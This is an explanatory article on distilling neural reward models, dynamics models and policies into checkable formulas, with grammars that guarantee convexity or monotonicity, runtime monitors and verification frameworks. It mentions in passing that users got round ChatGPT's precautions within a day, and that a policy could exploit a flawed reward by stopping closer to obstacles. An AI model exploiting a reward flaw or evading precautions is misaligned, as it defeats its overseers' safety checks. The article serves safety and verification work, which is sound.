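# Replacing Learned Reward Models, Dynamics Models and Policies with Symbolic Forms That Can Be Checked

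## Why would an overseer want a formula in place of a network?

Symbolic distillation means fitting a formula, a decision tree or a short program to the input-output behaviour of a trained neural network, or of one part of it. The network is called the teacher, and the symbolic form that copies it is the student. This appeals for AI safety because a person can read a short formula and a machine can often prove things about it, whereas a network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights, almost none of which means anything alone. The overseer is whoever has to decide whether a system may run, such as a regulator or an engineer signing off a controller.

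### A robot that has to brake

The state of a warehouse robot rolling towards a shelf, for example, can be described by two numbers, its distance *d* from the shelf and its speed *v*. At each time step, of length *τ*, the robot chooses a deceleration *a* between zero and its brakes' maximum, *b*. A learning system for this robot may have three learned components. The dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The reward model scores states or actions, high for stopping promptly with room to spare and low for touching the shelf. The policy chooses the action in each state. Any of the three can be a network, in which case its designers learn what it does mainly by testing it.

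In symbolic form, the same components take a few lines. Until the robot stands still, its next speed is *v* − *aτ* and its next distance is *d* − *vτ* + ½*aτ*². A policy could brake fully whenever *d* ≤ *vτ* + *v*²/2*b* and otherwise hold the present speed. The term *v*²/2*b* is the distance the robot needs to stop. Suppose it has at least that much room now. If the policy doesn't brake, the robot covers *vτ* during the tick, and the rule ensures that the remaining room still exceeds the stopping distance. If the policy brakes, the room and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. In both cases the robot keeps enough room to stop, so it cannot hit the shelf.

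That argument is a small case of verification, which means proving, by a mathematical or mechanical procedure, that a stated property holds for every input in a stated domain. If the property fails, a verifier can return a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Testing gives much weaker assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day.

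Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's. A fidelity figure means little unless we know the set of inputs and whether the figure is an average or a worst case. Suppose a formula agrees with a braking network to within one per cent on average over ten thousand logged states, nearly all of them with the shelf far away. The few states close to the shelf, where a mistake would cause a collision, barely affect that average.

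### What a shape is worth

Some useful properties concern only the shape of a function. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the robot chooses its braking force by minimising a cost (a reward with the sign reversed), and the search stops at a force *x* from which every small change makes things worse. With an arbitrary learned cost, a much better force *y* may lie elsewhere, beyond a hump. A convex cost has no such false local minima. If *y* were better, the graph between *x* and *y* would have to stay on or below a line that slopes down from *x*, so some small step towards *y* would already have lowered the cost.

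The robot's next speed and next distance both change linearly with the braking force *a*, so a cost that is convex in the next state is also convex in *a*. An overseer who knows this doesn't need to worry that the optimiser got stuck at a poor local minimum, but the cost could still measure the wrong thing.

A function is monotone in an input if it never decreases (or never increases) as that input grows. If a robot's reward is monotone and non-decreasing in the clearance left when it stops, more clearance cannot lower the reward while the other inputs stay the same. A learned reward model may well give lower scores for more clearance over some range, perhaps where training data were sparse, and a policy trained on those scores gets more reward by stopping closer to the obstacle. Monotonicity rules this out over the whole input range. The guarantee is modest, though. A robot that gains clearance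 by driving slowly also takes longer, which may lower its total reward. A reward that ignores clearance altogether is also monotone.

### Replace, audit or stand guard

What an overseer needs from a student depends on how the student is used. It can be deployed instead of the network. One route to verification that Dalrymple and colleagues list is to replace the networks in a deployed system, or in its key modules, with conventional, formally verifiable software. The proof then applies directly to the software that runs. Fidelity to the teacher affects how well the robot performs, but the safety argument does not depend on it. The braking rule above would be safe even if no network had ever behaved that way.

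An auditor may instead leave the network in service and use the formula to understand it. A formula fitted to the reward model might show, for instance, that the score stops depending on clearance beyond half a metre. The formula then serves as evidence about the network, so its value depends almost entirely on how closely it matches the network's behaviour. Whether a proof about the formula also holds for the network is a separate, hard question.

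A student can also run beside the network as a check. The network drives the robot, and at each tick the formula computes whether there is still room to stop. If there isn't, the brakes take over. This student need not imitate the network. It has to recognise danger correctly, and if it errs on the cautious side, the robot will sometimes stop needlessly. Dalrymple and colleagues add that switching off a failing controller can be dangerous, as in a moving car, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, describes the same arrangement of main controller, runtime monitor and backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of the whole system.

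### Learning in a network, running in code

The case for outright replacement comes mostly from *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which argues that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution". A network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so training can follow a gradient, which indicates at each step how to improve. Searching for a Python program that does the same job is harder because the set of possible programs is discrete and exponentially large, with no gradient to follow. Once training ends, though, a network is just one massively parallel way of computing a function, and others can be as efficient. The paper therefore proposes letting the network discover the algorithm, moving the algorithm into ordinary code, proving that the code meets a specification, and running the code instead of the network.

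They divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and generating the proof. They think humans should keep control of the specification, with help from AI. They say a language model could write the code directly, or a second AI with full access to a trained network's weights could work out what the network has learned and re-express it as code. The second approach is automated mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings). Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A checker for the formal language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python.

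Tegmark gave a tiny worked example in the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023). He described training a small recurrent network to add binary numbers. An automated procedure then turned the network into Python code, and his team proved in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

Evidence on writing and proving code is much broader. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications and asked for code with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny code correct, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, so the 2025 figures are now a lower bound. But these tasks start from a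 specification rather than a trained network, so the results support the second half of the argument but provide no evidence about extraction.

Extraction is the weaker half. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance once verified software replicates what a network does, and they note that older methods already beat networks at some basic tasks, such as interpolation in few dimensions. A braking rule with two inputs is that sort of task. Recognising a shelf in a camera image involves many more inputs, and no one has shown that a compact program can do it. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some networks will remain and someone must deal with their risks. Tegmark's second talk under the title *Provably Safe AI* (2025) conjectures that the extractable share of a network's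 knowledge may grow with its intelligence, since humans can write down some of what they know and cats can write down none. No measurements support this yet.

### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues treat replacement as part of a wider framework they call guaranteed safe AI. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a full proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

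The robot's components map onto this only roughly. Its dynamics model is a small world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would give. They place a trained black-box simulator near the bottom and models that human experts have fully audited a good deal higher, so turning a learned dynamics model into readable equations moves it up that scale. The reward model corresponds to part of the specification. Bounded reward functions are a special case of specifications, which can also contain statements about sequences of events or about what would have happened otherwise. The reward must be bounded so that a system can satisfy its specification completely, at which point the pressure to optimise stops. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it a serious problem that learned reward models are typically uninterpretable.

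The policy under test can remain a black box if the verifier can show that the policy or its outputs are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention extracting a readable policy and proving it safe directly, with no separate world model. They suspect this is often harder, since the rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a policy that plays chess well, but they leave the question to experiment.

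Every such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, with *ε* at one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after 100 seconds, though the true probability may be much higher.

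*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has been trying to build this machinery since 2024 and has changed course twice. In late 2025 its founding director, David Dalrymple, dropped a planned effort to develop specialised machine learning. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities by default. The programme moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, a category that includes a braking robot, and put cybersecurity first. Ammann, his successor as director, also writes that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

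For neural controllers, Ammann's thesis favours keeping the network and training a certificate for it, rather than replacing it. The certificate is a second mathematical object that takes little compute to check and whose existence implies the safety property. Tegmark's group was verifying the messaging app Signal in late 2025. Both efforts may produce tools that distillation can use, but neither tests distillation at scale.

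### Does a proof only move the difficulty?

The proof of the braking rule assumed that the brakes deliver 1 metre per second squared. If the floor is wet and they deliver only half that, the proof still contains no error, but its assumption no longer holds. At 2 metres per second, with a tick of a tenth of a second, the rule starts braking 2.2 metres from the shelf. The robot now needs 4 metres to stop, so it hits the shelf at about 1.3 metres per second.

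The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and he would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesisers should prove their output safe for humans, which would require far more knowledge of biology than we have now. In *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, Mayer (2023) asks how a formal specification would refer to a human being. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that formal specifications are not always complete or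 consistent, and treats repairing them as part of the work.

The advocates accept much of this. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must audit these carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs open to dispute. They also want a monitor that watches for signs that the model is wrong. A robot, for example, can detect almost at once that it is slowing less than its formula predicts. Even Mayer grants that a statement of what counts as correct is usually shorter than the program that achieves it.

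The reply seems right for a braking robot, because a safety engineer can read, doubt and test the assumption that "the brakes deliver at least *b*". It is much less convincing for "do no harm", because the specification may be as hard to write and check as the system itself. Convexity and monotonicity are among the easier properties to specify and check. An overseer can require that a reward never fall as clearance grows without defining harm, but someone still has to make sure that the sensor measures clearance.

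The search for a formula can even guarantee such properties if it uses a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions, that only produces formulas of the right shape. People who distil AI components mostly do not use grammars of this kind, and the two lines of work have developed largely separately. Researchers who build shape-guaranteeing grammars mostly fit formulas to data from physics and engineering, while those who distil reward models and policies mostly produce trees, programs or written scoring rubrics, and check the shape afterwards if they check it at all.

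## How is a formula extracted from a trained network?

The usual method is to run the network, or one component of it, on many inputs, record the outputs, and search a space of mathematical expressions for a short formula that reproduces the input-output pairs. This method does not use the network's weights. The search is called symbolic regression. Scientists use the same technique to find laws in measurements, and distillation applies it to a network's outputs instead.

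*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) implements the method as a software package for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. The user picks a component, which can be anything that turns one list of numbers into another, and SymTorch wraps it in code that records its inputs and outputs. The user then runs the network on sample data to collect these records. If the component has several outputs, SymTorch looks for a separate formula for each.

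Choosing the sample data needs as much care as choosing the component, because the search compares the formula with the network only on those inputs. The warehouse robot's logs contain few states close to the shelf, so the search would barely test the formula there. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic inputs for their teachers instead of recording real training runs, partly because real runs can give a skewed sample.

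### Breeding formulas

SymTorch passes the recorded pairs to PySR, an open-source program that searches for formulas by roughly imitating evolution. PySR stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. Suppose a network in the robot has learned to predict stopping distance from speed. If the brakes slow the robot at 1 metre per second squared, the right formula is 0.5 × *v* × *v*. Its tree has five nodes: two multiplications, two copies of *v* and one constant. A formula's length, or complexity, is its number of nodes, though users can make an operator such as sine count for more.

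With the default settings in its *API Reference*, PySR evolves 31 populations of 27 formulas each, side by side. It repeatedly draws 15 formulas from a population, nearly always picks the fittest, and alters a copy of it. The change is usually a mutation, such as adding or deleting a node, swapping one operator for another, or slightly adjusting a constant. About one time in forty, it is a crossover, in which two formulas exchange branches. Fitness depends on accuracy and length, with an adjustment for how common each length already is, so that short formulas survive alongside long ones.

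A mutation could turn 0.7 × *v* into 0.7 × *v* × *v*, which has the right shape but overestimates every stopping distance by 40%. PySR therefore runs a conventional numerical optimiser on the constants, which would change 0.7 to 0.5. Without that step, a formula with the right shape could easily lose to a worse one with better-tuned constants. PySR also simplifies formulas (*x* + *x* + *x* becomes 3*x*) and moves good ones between populations.

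As it searches, PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each length. Those that fit better than every shorter formula make up the Pareto front. The user chooses which operators the search may use and can forbid combinations such as a sine inside a sine. Limits like these keep formulas readable, but guaranteeing convexity or monotonicity requires a much more carefully designed grammar.

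### Choosing one formula

The front may hold a dozen formulas, and someone has to pick one. PySR offers a score for this. Let *L* be a formula's loss (its error on the recorded pairs) and *C* its length, and let *L*′ and *C*′ be the loss and length of the next shorter formula on the front. Then

score = ln(*L*′ / *L*) / (*C* − *C*′).

The score measures the proportional drop in error per extra node. Suppose the front has a loss of 0.10 at length 5, 0.01 at length 7 and 0.009 at length 11. Going from 5 to 7 divides the loss by ten, which gives ln(10)/2, or about 1.15. Going from 7 to 11 removes only a tenth of the remaining loss and adds four nodes, which gives ln(0.01/0.009)/4, or about 0.03, so the formula of length 7 is selected.

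By default, PySR applies the score only to formulas whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest on the front. Here the cut-off is 0.0135, so the formula of length 7 is still eligible. The filter helps because a formula can score highly for improving on shorter ones and still fit the data poorly. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) lists the front for a simulated inverse-square force in two dimensions. By these figures, the score alone would select the formula of length 12, which leaves out one of the two directions and has nine times the error of the best formula. With the filter, the score selects the formula of length 20, which includes both directions.

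Even the filtered score may not pick the best formula. Goldie and colleagues distilled meta-learned reinforcement learning algorithms, in which a trained network replaces part of the training procedure, such as the rule that updates an agent's weights. They consistently got better agents from the most accurate formula on the front than from PySR's balanced choice, but don't report how much better. A plausible reason is that training applies an update rule thousands of times, so small errors add up.

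The right choice therefore depends on how the formula will be used. An auditor who wants to see roughly what a component does may accept losing a tenth of the accuracy for a formula with four fewer nodes. An engineer who will run the formula in place of the network has less reason to accept that loss, as long as a verifier can still handle the longer expression.

### Putting the formula in the network's place

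SymTorch can then replace the component with the formula. Performance usually drops at first, because the formula only approximates the component and the rest of the network has adapted to the component's outputs. To correct this, Tan and colleagues train the remaining weights a little longer while holding the formula fixed, as they did after distilling a network that had learned the chaotic Lorenz equations. This works because gradients can pass through a formula as they do through a layer. Cranmer and colleagues instead kept the form of their formulas and refitted the constants to the original data, which removes errors that build up when one approximation is fitted to another.

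Either repair changes the system, so an overseer has to measure fidelity again after the refit. The earlier figure applies to a formula that is no longer in use.

### Why use a teacher at all?

Training a network before searching for a formula that fits the data helps mainly because a network with the right structure can split one hard search into several easy ones.

Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, which represent particles as points and their interactions as links. One small network, the edge model, takes two particles and produces a message, which is a short list of numbers. The graph network adds up all the messages that reach a particle, and a second small network, the node model, turns the sum into that particle's acceleration. The researchers trained the whole network to predict accelerations and then distilled the two models separately.

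Suppose each of the two functions needs a search through *N* candidates. Without the network, the data show only the functions' combined effect, so the search has to find both at once among *N*² combinations. With the network, each function has its own recorded inputs and outputs and can be searched for separately, so Tan and colleagues put the total at 2*N*. If *N* is a billion, that is two billion candidates instead of a billion billion.

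To test what happens without the split, Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa, an older symbolic regression program, the raw features of every particle in a six-body simulation. The search converged on meaningless formulas that fitted badly. One computed a particle's acceleration from the coordinates of three others, without using the particle's own position.

The messages should correspond to forces because the node model has to predict the net force from their sum. Ignoring mass, let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the forces that two neighbours exert on a particle, *e*₁ and *e*₂ their messages, and *φ* the node model. If the network predicts perfectly with one neighbour, then *φ*(*e*₁) = *f*₁. If it also predicts perfectly with two, then *φ*(*e*₁ + *e*₂) = *f*₁ + *f*₂ = *φ*(*e*₁) + *φ*(*e*₂), so the node model has to be linear in the messages. When a message has as many components as the force, we can invert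 this relation, and each message component must be a linear combination of the true force's components. A message with 100 components has no such restriction, and the network can spread the force among them in infinitely many ways.

A teacher network can also fill in missing data. Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten temperature readings from a simulated rod, with a penalty for violating the heat equation. They then sampled the network at 5,000 points and distilled it into a formula. The search returned sin(3.144*x*) · *e*^(−1.981*t*), while the exact solution is sin(π*x*) · *e*^(−1.974*t*). This result was largely due to the researchers, who had built the governing equation into the training.

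### Recovering known forces

Simulated particles make a good test because the right answer is known. Both groups simulated electric charges, springs, and forces that vary as 1/*r* and 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance between two particles, and varied how tightly the teacher had to compress its messages. Cranmer and colleagues counted whole simulations, four in two dimensions and four in three. Tan and colleagues worked in two dimensions and counted message components, two for each force.

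| How the teacher's messages were limited | Cranmer and colleagues: simulations recovered, of 8 | Tan and colleagues: message components recovered, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 components, no limit | 0 | 4 |
| As many components as dimensions | 8 | 8 |
| Penalty on the size of messages (L1) | 6 | 6 |
| Penalty that pulls messages towards random noise (KL) | 4 | 4 |
| Gradual pruning of components | not tried | 8 |

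The 2026 counts are somewhat generous because they include formulas with a small stray constant or with one of the two directions missing. SymTorch adds pruning during training, which switches off the message components that vary least. Tan and colleagues present this as a way to avoid needing the system's dimension beforehand, although in their experiments the pruning still stopped at the right number of components. Each search took about ten minutes on a laptop chip.

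Prediction error is almost useless for telling which teachers will distil well, because two networks can predict equally well when only one of them contains a part that corresponds to the law. In the 2020 work on springs in two dimensions, the unlimited teacher had a test error of 0.047 and the teacher with two-component messages had 0.046. But a linear combination of the true forces explained only 3% of the variation in the unlimited teacher's main messages, and essentially all of the variation in the other teacher's.

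We can follow the score on real output using SymTorch's front for the 1/*r*² force. Here *m*₂ is the mass of the other particle, and Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the distances between the two particles along each axis. Each formula also has an added constant, and the table leaves out overall multipliers.

| Length | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δ*x* / *r*³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | *m*₂ Δ*x* / *r*³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
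| 16 | *m*₂ (Δ*x* + Δ*y*) / *r*³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | *m*₂ (Δ*x* + 0.59 Δ*y*) / *r*³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (*m*₂ + 0.06)(Δ*x* + 0.59 Δ*y*) / *r*³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The formula of length 18 narrowly scores best, and it has the correct form, since dividing a displacement by *r*³ gives a force that falls off as 1/*r*². The 0.59 comes from how this particular network happened to mix the two directions and has no physical meaning.

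Both groups also helped the searches by supplying the precomputed distance *r* and displacements, whereas the networks had received only raw positions. Someone who didn't already suspect that forces depend on distance would have faced a harder search.

Cranmer and colleagues then applied the method to a problem with no known answer, predicting how densely matter gathers around a clump of dark matter from the clumps nearby. Their extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, against 0.121 for one designed by hand. They then repeated the work with the densest fifth of the clumps left out of training. The formula was less accurate than the network on the training data, with an error of 0.081 against 0.063, but clearly more accurate on the excluded clumps, with 0.089 against 0.142. Because the researchers had refitted the formula's constants to the data, it kept the form derived from the network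 but did not reproduce the network's exact behaviour.

This result gives reason to hope that short formulas generalise better than networks. But Goldie and colleagues looked for the same benefit in learned training algorithms and concluded that distilling them into formulas is unlikely to improve performance. The results may well differ because physical systems often follow short laws, while nobody knows whether a good rule for training agents can be written as a short formula.

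### Why extraction fails

The number of possible formulas grows rapidly as inputs are added. For example, a formula can be written as a tree with eight leaves, each holding an input, joined by seven operators that each combine two branches. There are 429 possible tree shapes. With four operators to choose from, there are 4⁷ ways to assign the operators, and with *n* inputs there are *n*⁸ ways to fill the leaves. That makes about 1.8 billion formulas for two inputs and 180 million billion for twenty, before counting constants. Many of these are the same formula written differently, but the hundred-millionfold increase is still too large for the search to handle.

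Goldie and colleagues ran into this problem. Distilling a network into a formula worked about as well as distilling it into another network for an algorithm with seven inputs, all built from two underlying quantities. It struggled with a learned optimiser that had eight inputs, although in one of the two training settings the original network had itself failed to learn, so distillation could not have succeeded there. With an optimiser called OPEN, which has 20 inputs, the search produced formulas that were almost constant. They didn't attempt networks with memory, because feeding in the last 20 time steps would have required more than 380 variables.

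They also started from a human-designed algorithm and asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose better ones. They recommend this method over symbolic distillation in nearly every case where a decent starting algorithm exists, though it too failed on OPEN when the search started from plain gradient descent. Language models have improved a great deal since, so their advantage over distillation has probably grown. But an algorithm written this way is not a copy of any network, so an auditor cannot use it to learn what an existing network does.

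To get around the explosion, Tan and colleagues compress the inputs before distilling layers of a language model. Compression loses some information, and it doesn't help if the function of interest is mixed with others. Tan and colleagues warn that a network may spread one relationship across several components, each holding a fragment that makes no sense alone. The unlimited teachers in the force experiments are a mild case of this. Tan and colleagues also cite work by Vafa and colleagues on transformers (the kind of network used in language models) that predicted planetary orbits accurately. Formulas fitted to those predictions gave different force laws for different samples, and none of them was Newton's.

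Even a cleanly separated component may not compute what its designers intended. SymTorch's formulas for the 1/*r* and 1/*r*² forces omit the mass of the particle being pulled, although the true force depends on it. The edge model had apparently learned accelerations rather than forces, so the node model only had to pass on their sum. The complete network predicts the same motion either way, so an auditor who reads one component's formula has to know what the neighbouring components do with its output.

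### Smoothing the teacher

A network can also fit its data well with a function that jumps around between data points, which no short formula can match. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, tried to prevent this by adding a penalty for roughness to the usual penalty for error when training the teacher network.

They compared two penalties. The Jacobian penalty sums the squared partial derivatives of the network's output with respect to each input at the training points. This makes the network flatter near the data, but it can still bend sharply elsewhere. The Lipschitz penalty limits how fast the output can change anywhere by penalising the most that each layer's weights can stretch its input. It takes less compute, but it may flatten sharp features that are present in the data.

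Dhar and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of 20 regression datasets. The students were formulas produced by gplearn, a simple symbolic regression program, run for only ten generations. Each formula was scored on test data by *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a formula no better than always guessing the average. On average, *R*² was 0.053 higher for students of Jacobian-smoothed teachers than for students of ordinary teachers, and 0.036 higher for students of Lipschitz-smoothed teachers. Both differences were highly statistically significant.

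The averages slightly overstate the method's typical benefit. Three datasets account for more than half of the Jacobian gain, including one of football players where *R*² rose from 0.11 to 0.33. The gain was about 0.03 on the median dataset and 0.0015 on a power-plant dataset. In 14 of the 20 datasets, even the formulas from Jacobian-smoothed teachers stayed below an *R*² of 0.5. The comparison also doesn't include formulas fitted directly to the data, so it shows that a smooth teacher works better than a jagged one, but not that using either works better than having no teacher.

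Smoothing also makes the teacher less accurate. Dhar and colleagues call the drop small, but on Californian house prices a Jacobian penalty of weight 0.1 cut the network's own *R*² from 0.77 to 0.63, and a weight of 0.3 cut it to 0.56. That may not matter to someone who plans to discard the network, as long as the final formula improves. But an auditor has to check a network that already exists, and smoothing it would produce a different one. The reported gains are also gains in accuracy on the data, so they don't show whether the formulas became more faithful copies of their teachers.

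### Formulas for one neighbourhood

When no short formula fits a component everywhere, one may still fit near a single input. Fong and Motani introduced SLIME, a method for finding such local formulas, in 2025, and SymTorch includes it. SLIME takes the real data points closest to a chosen input, adds random points around that input, and fits a formula to the network's outputs at all these points. It extends LIME, an older method that fits only a weighted sum of the inputs.

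Tan and colleagues compared the two on eight datasets, at five inputs in each, and SLIME usually matched the network much more closely. On Californian house prices, SLIME's squared error was between 0.2 and 0.7, while LIME's was between 9 and 24. But at three of those five inputs, SLIME's formula still matched the network less closely than a constant would have. Even a good local formula applies only near the input it was fitted around. It might explain why the robot braked at one moment, but a proof about the formula would not cover the rest of the warehouse.

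## How can a grammar guarantee that a formula is convex or monotone?

A grammar is a set of production rules, each of which gives something that may replace a symbol. *EGG-SR* (2025), a work on symbolic regression, illustrates this with four rules. The symbol *A* may become a product *A* × *A*, a constant *c*, a logarithm log(*A*) or the variable *x*₁. One derivation runs

*A* → *A* × *A* → *c* × *A* → *c* × log(*A*) → *c* × log(*x*₁).

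No *A* is left, so the formula is complete, and a numerical optimiser can fit *c* to the data. A search that builds formulas this way can produce only those that the rules allow. If every rule preserves a property, every candidate has it by construction, so there is no need to test each one.

These four rules don't guarantee that a formula is convex or monotone. A logarithm is concave, and the product of two convex formulas may not be convex. For example, *x* and *x*² are both convex, but their product *x*³ is not.

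### Building a convex grammar

Let *C* stand for any convex formula in *x*. Four rules are enough for a useful grammar:

- *C* → *P*, where *P* is a convex primitive: *x*², |*x*| or any linear expression *px* + *q*
- *C* → *C* + *C*
- *C* → *kC*, where *k* is a positive constant
- *C* → *N*(*C*), where *N* is a function that is convex and never decreases, such as *e*^*u* or max(*u*, 0)

To see why the rules work, we need convexity as an inequality. A function *g* is convex if, for any two inputs *x* and *y* and any *λ* between 0 and 1,

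*g*(*λx* + (1 − *λ*)*y*) ≤ *λg*(*x*) + (1 − *λ*)*g*(*y*).

This inequality is the earlier definition in symbols, with the graph on the left and the straight line on the right. If two functions satisfy it, adding their inequalities shows that their sum does too. Multiplying by a positive *k* also preserves the inequality, but a negative *k* would reverse it, so the grammar doesn't allow convex parts to be subtracted.

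The fourth rule depends on the composition rule: if *g* is convex, and *f* is convex and non-decreasing, then *f*(*g*(*x*)) is convex. The proof takes two lines:

*f*(*g*(*λx* + (1 − *λ*)*y*)) ≤ *f*(*λg*(*x*) + (1 − *λ*)*g*(*y*))

≤ *λf*(*g*(*x*)) + (1 − *λ*)*f*(*g*(*y*)).

The first line holds because *g* is convex and *f* never decreases, so a larger input to *f* cannot give a smaller output. The second holds because *f* is convex. The rule can fail if *f* decreases anywhere. For example, squaring and *x*² − 1 are both convex, but (*x*² − 1)² is not, because it is zero at −1 and 1 and rises to 1 between them. The grammar therefore includes *x*² among the primitives but not among the choices for *N*.

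Structural induction extends the result from single rules to the whole grammar. The shortest formulas are primitives, and we can check by hand that they are convex. Any longer formula is a sum, a positive multiple or an *N* of shorter formulas, and the three arguments above show that it is convex if the shorter ones are. So every formula the grammar can produce is convex, although a person has checked only three kinds of primitive, two outer functions and four rules.

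As an example, the grammar can produce a cost for the warehouse robot's braking force *a*:

*C* → *C* + *C* → 2*C* + *C* → 2*a*² + *C* → 2*a*² + *e*^*C* → 2*a*² + *e*^(1 − 2*a*).

The first term penalises harsh braking and the second penalises weak braking. The cost falls until *a* = 0.5 and rises afterwards, so it has no other local minimum.

### The matching monotone grammar

For a formula that must never decrease as *x* grows, the rules are looser:

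- *M* → *x*, or any constant
- *M* → *M* + *M*
- *M* → *kM*, where *k* is a positive constant
- *M* → *F*(*M*), where *F* is any non-decreasing function, such as *e*^*u*, *u*³ or tanh(*u*), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1

The induction is the same, but the composition step is shorter. If *x* ≤ *y*, then *g*(*x*) ≤ *g*(*y*), so *F*(*g*(*x*)) ≤ *F*(*g*(*y*)). With several inputs, any expression that does not contain *x* counts as a constant, so a reward can be monotone in clearance and take any shape in the other inputs.

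The grammar could derive a reward for the robot's clearance *s* as *M* → 3*M* → 3 tanh(*M*) → 3 tanh(2*M*) → 3 tanh(2*s*). The reward rises quickly, reaching 96% of its maximum at one metre, and never falls. It isn't convex, and the braking cost above isn't monotone, so an overseer who needs both properties has to use only ingredients that have both.

### Disciplined convex programming

The same rules can check an existing formula. Disciplined convex programming (DCP), which Grant, Boyd and Ye introduced in 2006, uses a library that records whether each function is convex or concave (curving downwards) and whether it rises or falls. A program then works through the formula's tree once, from the leaves to the root, and labels each part using the composition rules.

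Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is convex is much harder. Myhre (2025) notes in *DiscoverDCP* that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method settles every case without its running time growing extremely fast with the size of the problem. A formula with one input is often easy to check by differentiating it twice, but this becomes impractical for long formulas with many inputs. DCP avoids the difficulty by accepting only formulas that its rules can certify. These formulas still cover a large class of convex problems, and Katyal (2024) explains in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* that all of these problems can be rewritten in a standard form, the cone problem, for which efficient methods exist.

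DCP rejects some convex formulas. For example, √(1 + *x*²) is convex because its second derivative, (1 + *x*²)^(−3/2), is positive everywhere. But the formula applies a square root, which is concave, to 1 + *x*², which is convex, and no DCP rule covers that combination, so a checker rejects it. The same function is the length of an arrow from the origin to the point (1, *x*), and length is convex because one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. The checker accepts the function if it is written as a norm, the mathematical term for length.

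The way a formula is written matters even for *x*², which passes as a square but fails as *x* × *x*, the form PySR produced for the stopping distance earlier. So a rejection doesn't show that a formula is not convex. The designer of a grammar can always admit a missing function by proving once that it is convex and adding it as a primitive.

### Rejecting bad mutations

Myhre combined the DCP rules with PySR. The search can use addition, maximum, exponential, square, absolute value and a restricted form of multiplication. Each time PySR mutates a formula, the program checks the result against the rules. If the new formula breaks them, for example by subtracting a convex part, the program discards it or gives it an infinite loss.

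There is little evidence so far. Myhre shows one synthetic example with a single input, in which the hidden function is exp(*x* + max(*x*, −5*x*) + *x*²) + 4*x*. The search found a short formula, *e*^(3.2*x*) + *e*^(−4.9*x*), and a longer one that follows the hidden function more closely. For comparison, Myhre fitted the best convex quadratic. At *x* = −1, the hidden function is about 144, the short formula gives 134 and the quadratic gives 77. At *x* = 0, the values are 1, 2 and −4.9. The short formula captures the shape better than the quadratic, although it gives twice the true value at *x* = 0.

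Myhre doesn't report error figures or how many mutations the program rejects. The hidden function obeys the DCP rules, so the test doesn't cover convex functions that the rules exclude. Myhre expects formulas to do well against quadratics when there are many inputs, since a full quadratic in 20 variables has 231 coefficients. That may be true, but Goldie and colleagues found with OPEN that searches for formulas also struggle with 20 inputs.

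### Mutations that never leave the grammar

Checking every mutation wastes computation on candidates that the program then discards. In *Discovering Thermodynamically Admissible Dissipation Potentials via Grammar-Based Symbolic Regression*, Califano and Ciambella (2026) designed mutations that can't break the rules.

The model covers materials such as filled rubber, which turn some of the work done on them into heat. A driving force *A* changes a hidden internal strain at a rate equal to the slope of a function *φ*(*A*), called the dissipation potential. The material loses energy at the rate *A* × *φ*′(*A*). This rate cannot be negative under the second law of thermodynamics, since the material would then create usable energy from nothing.

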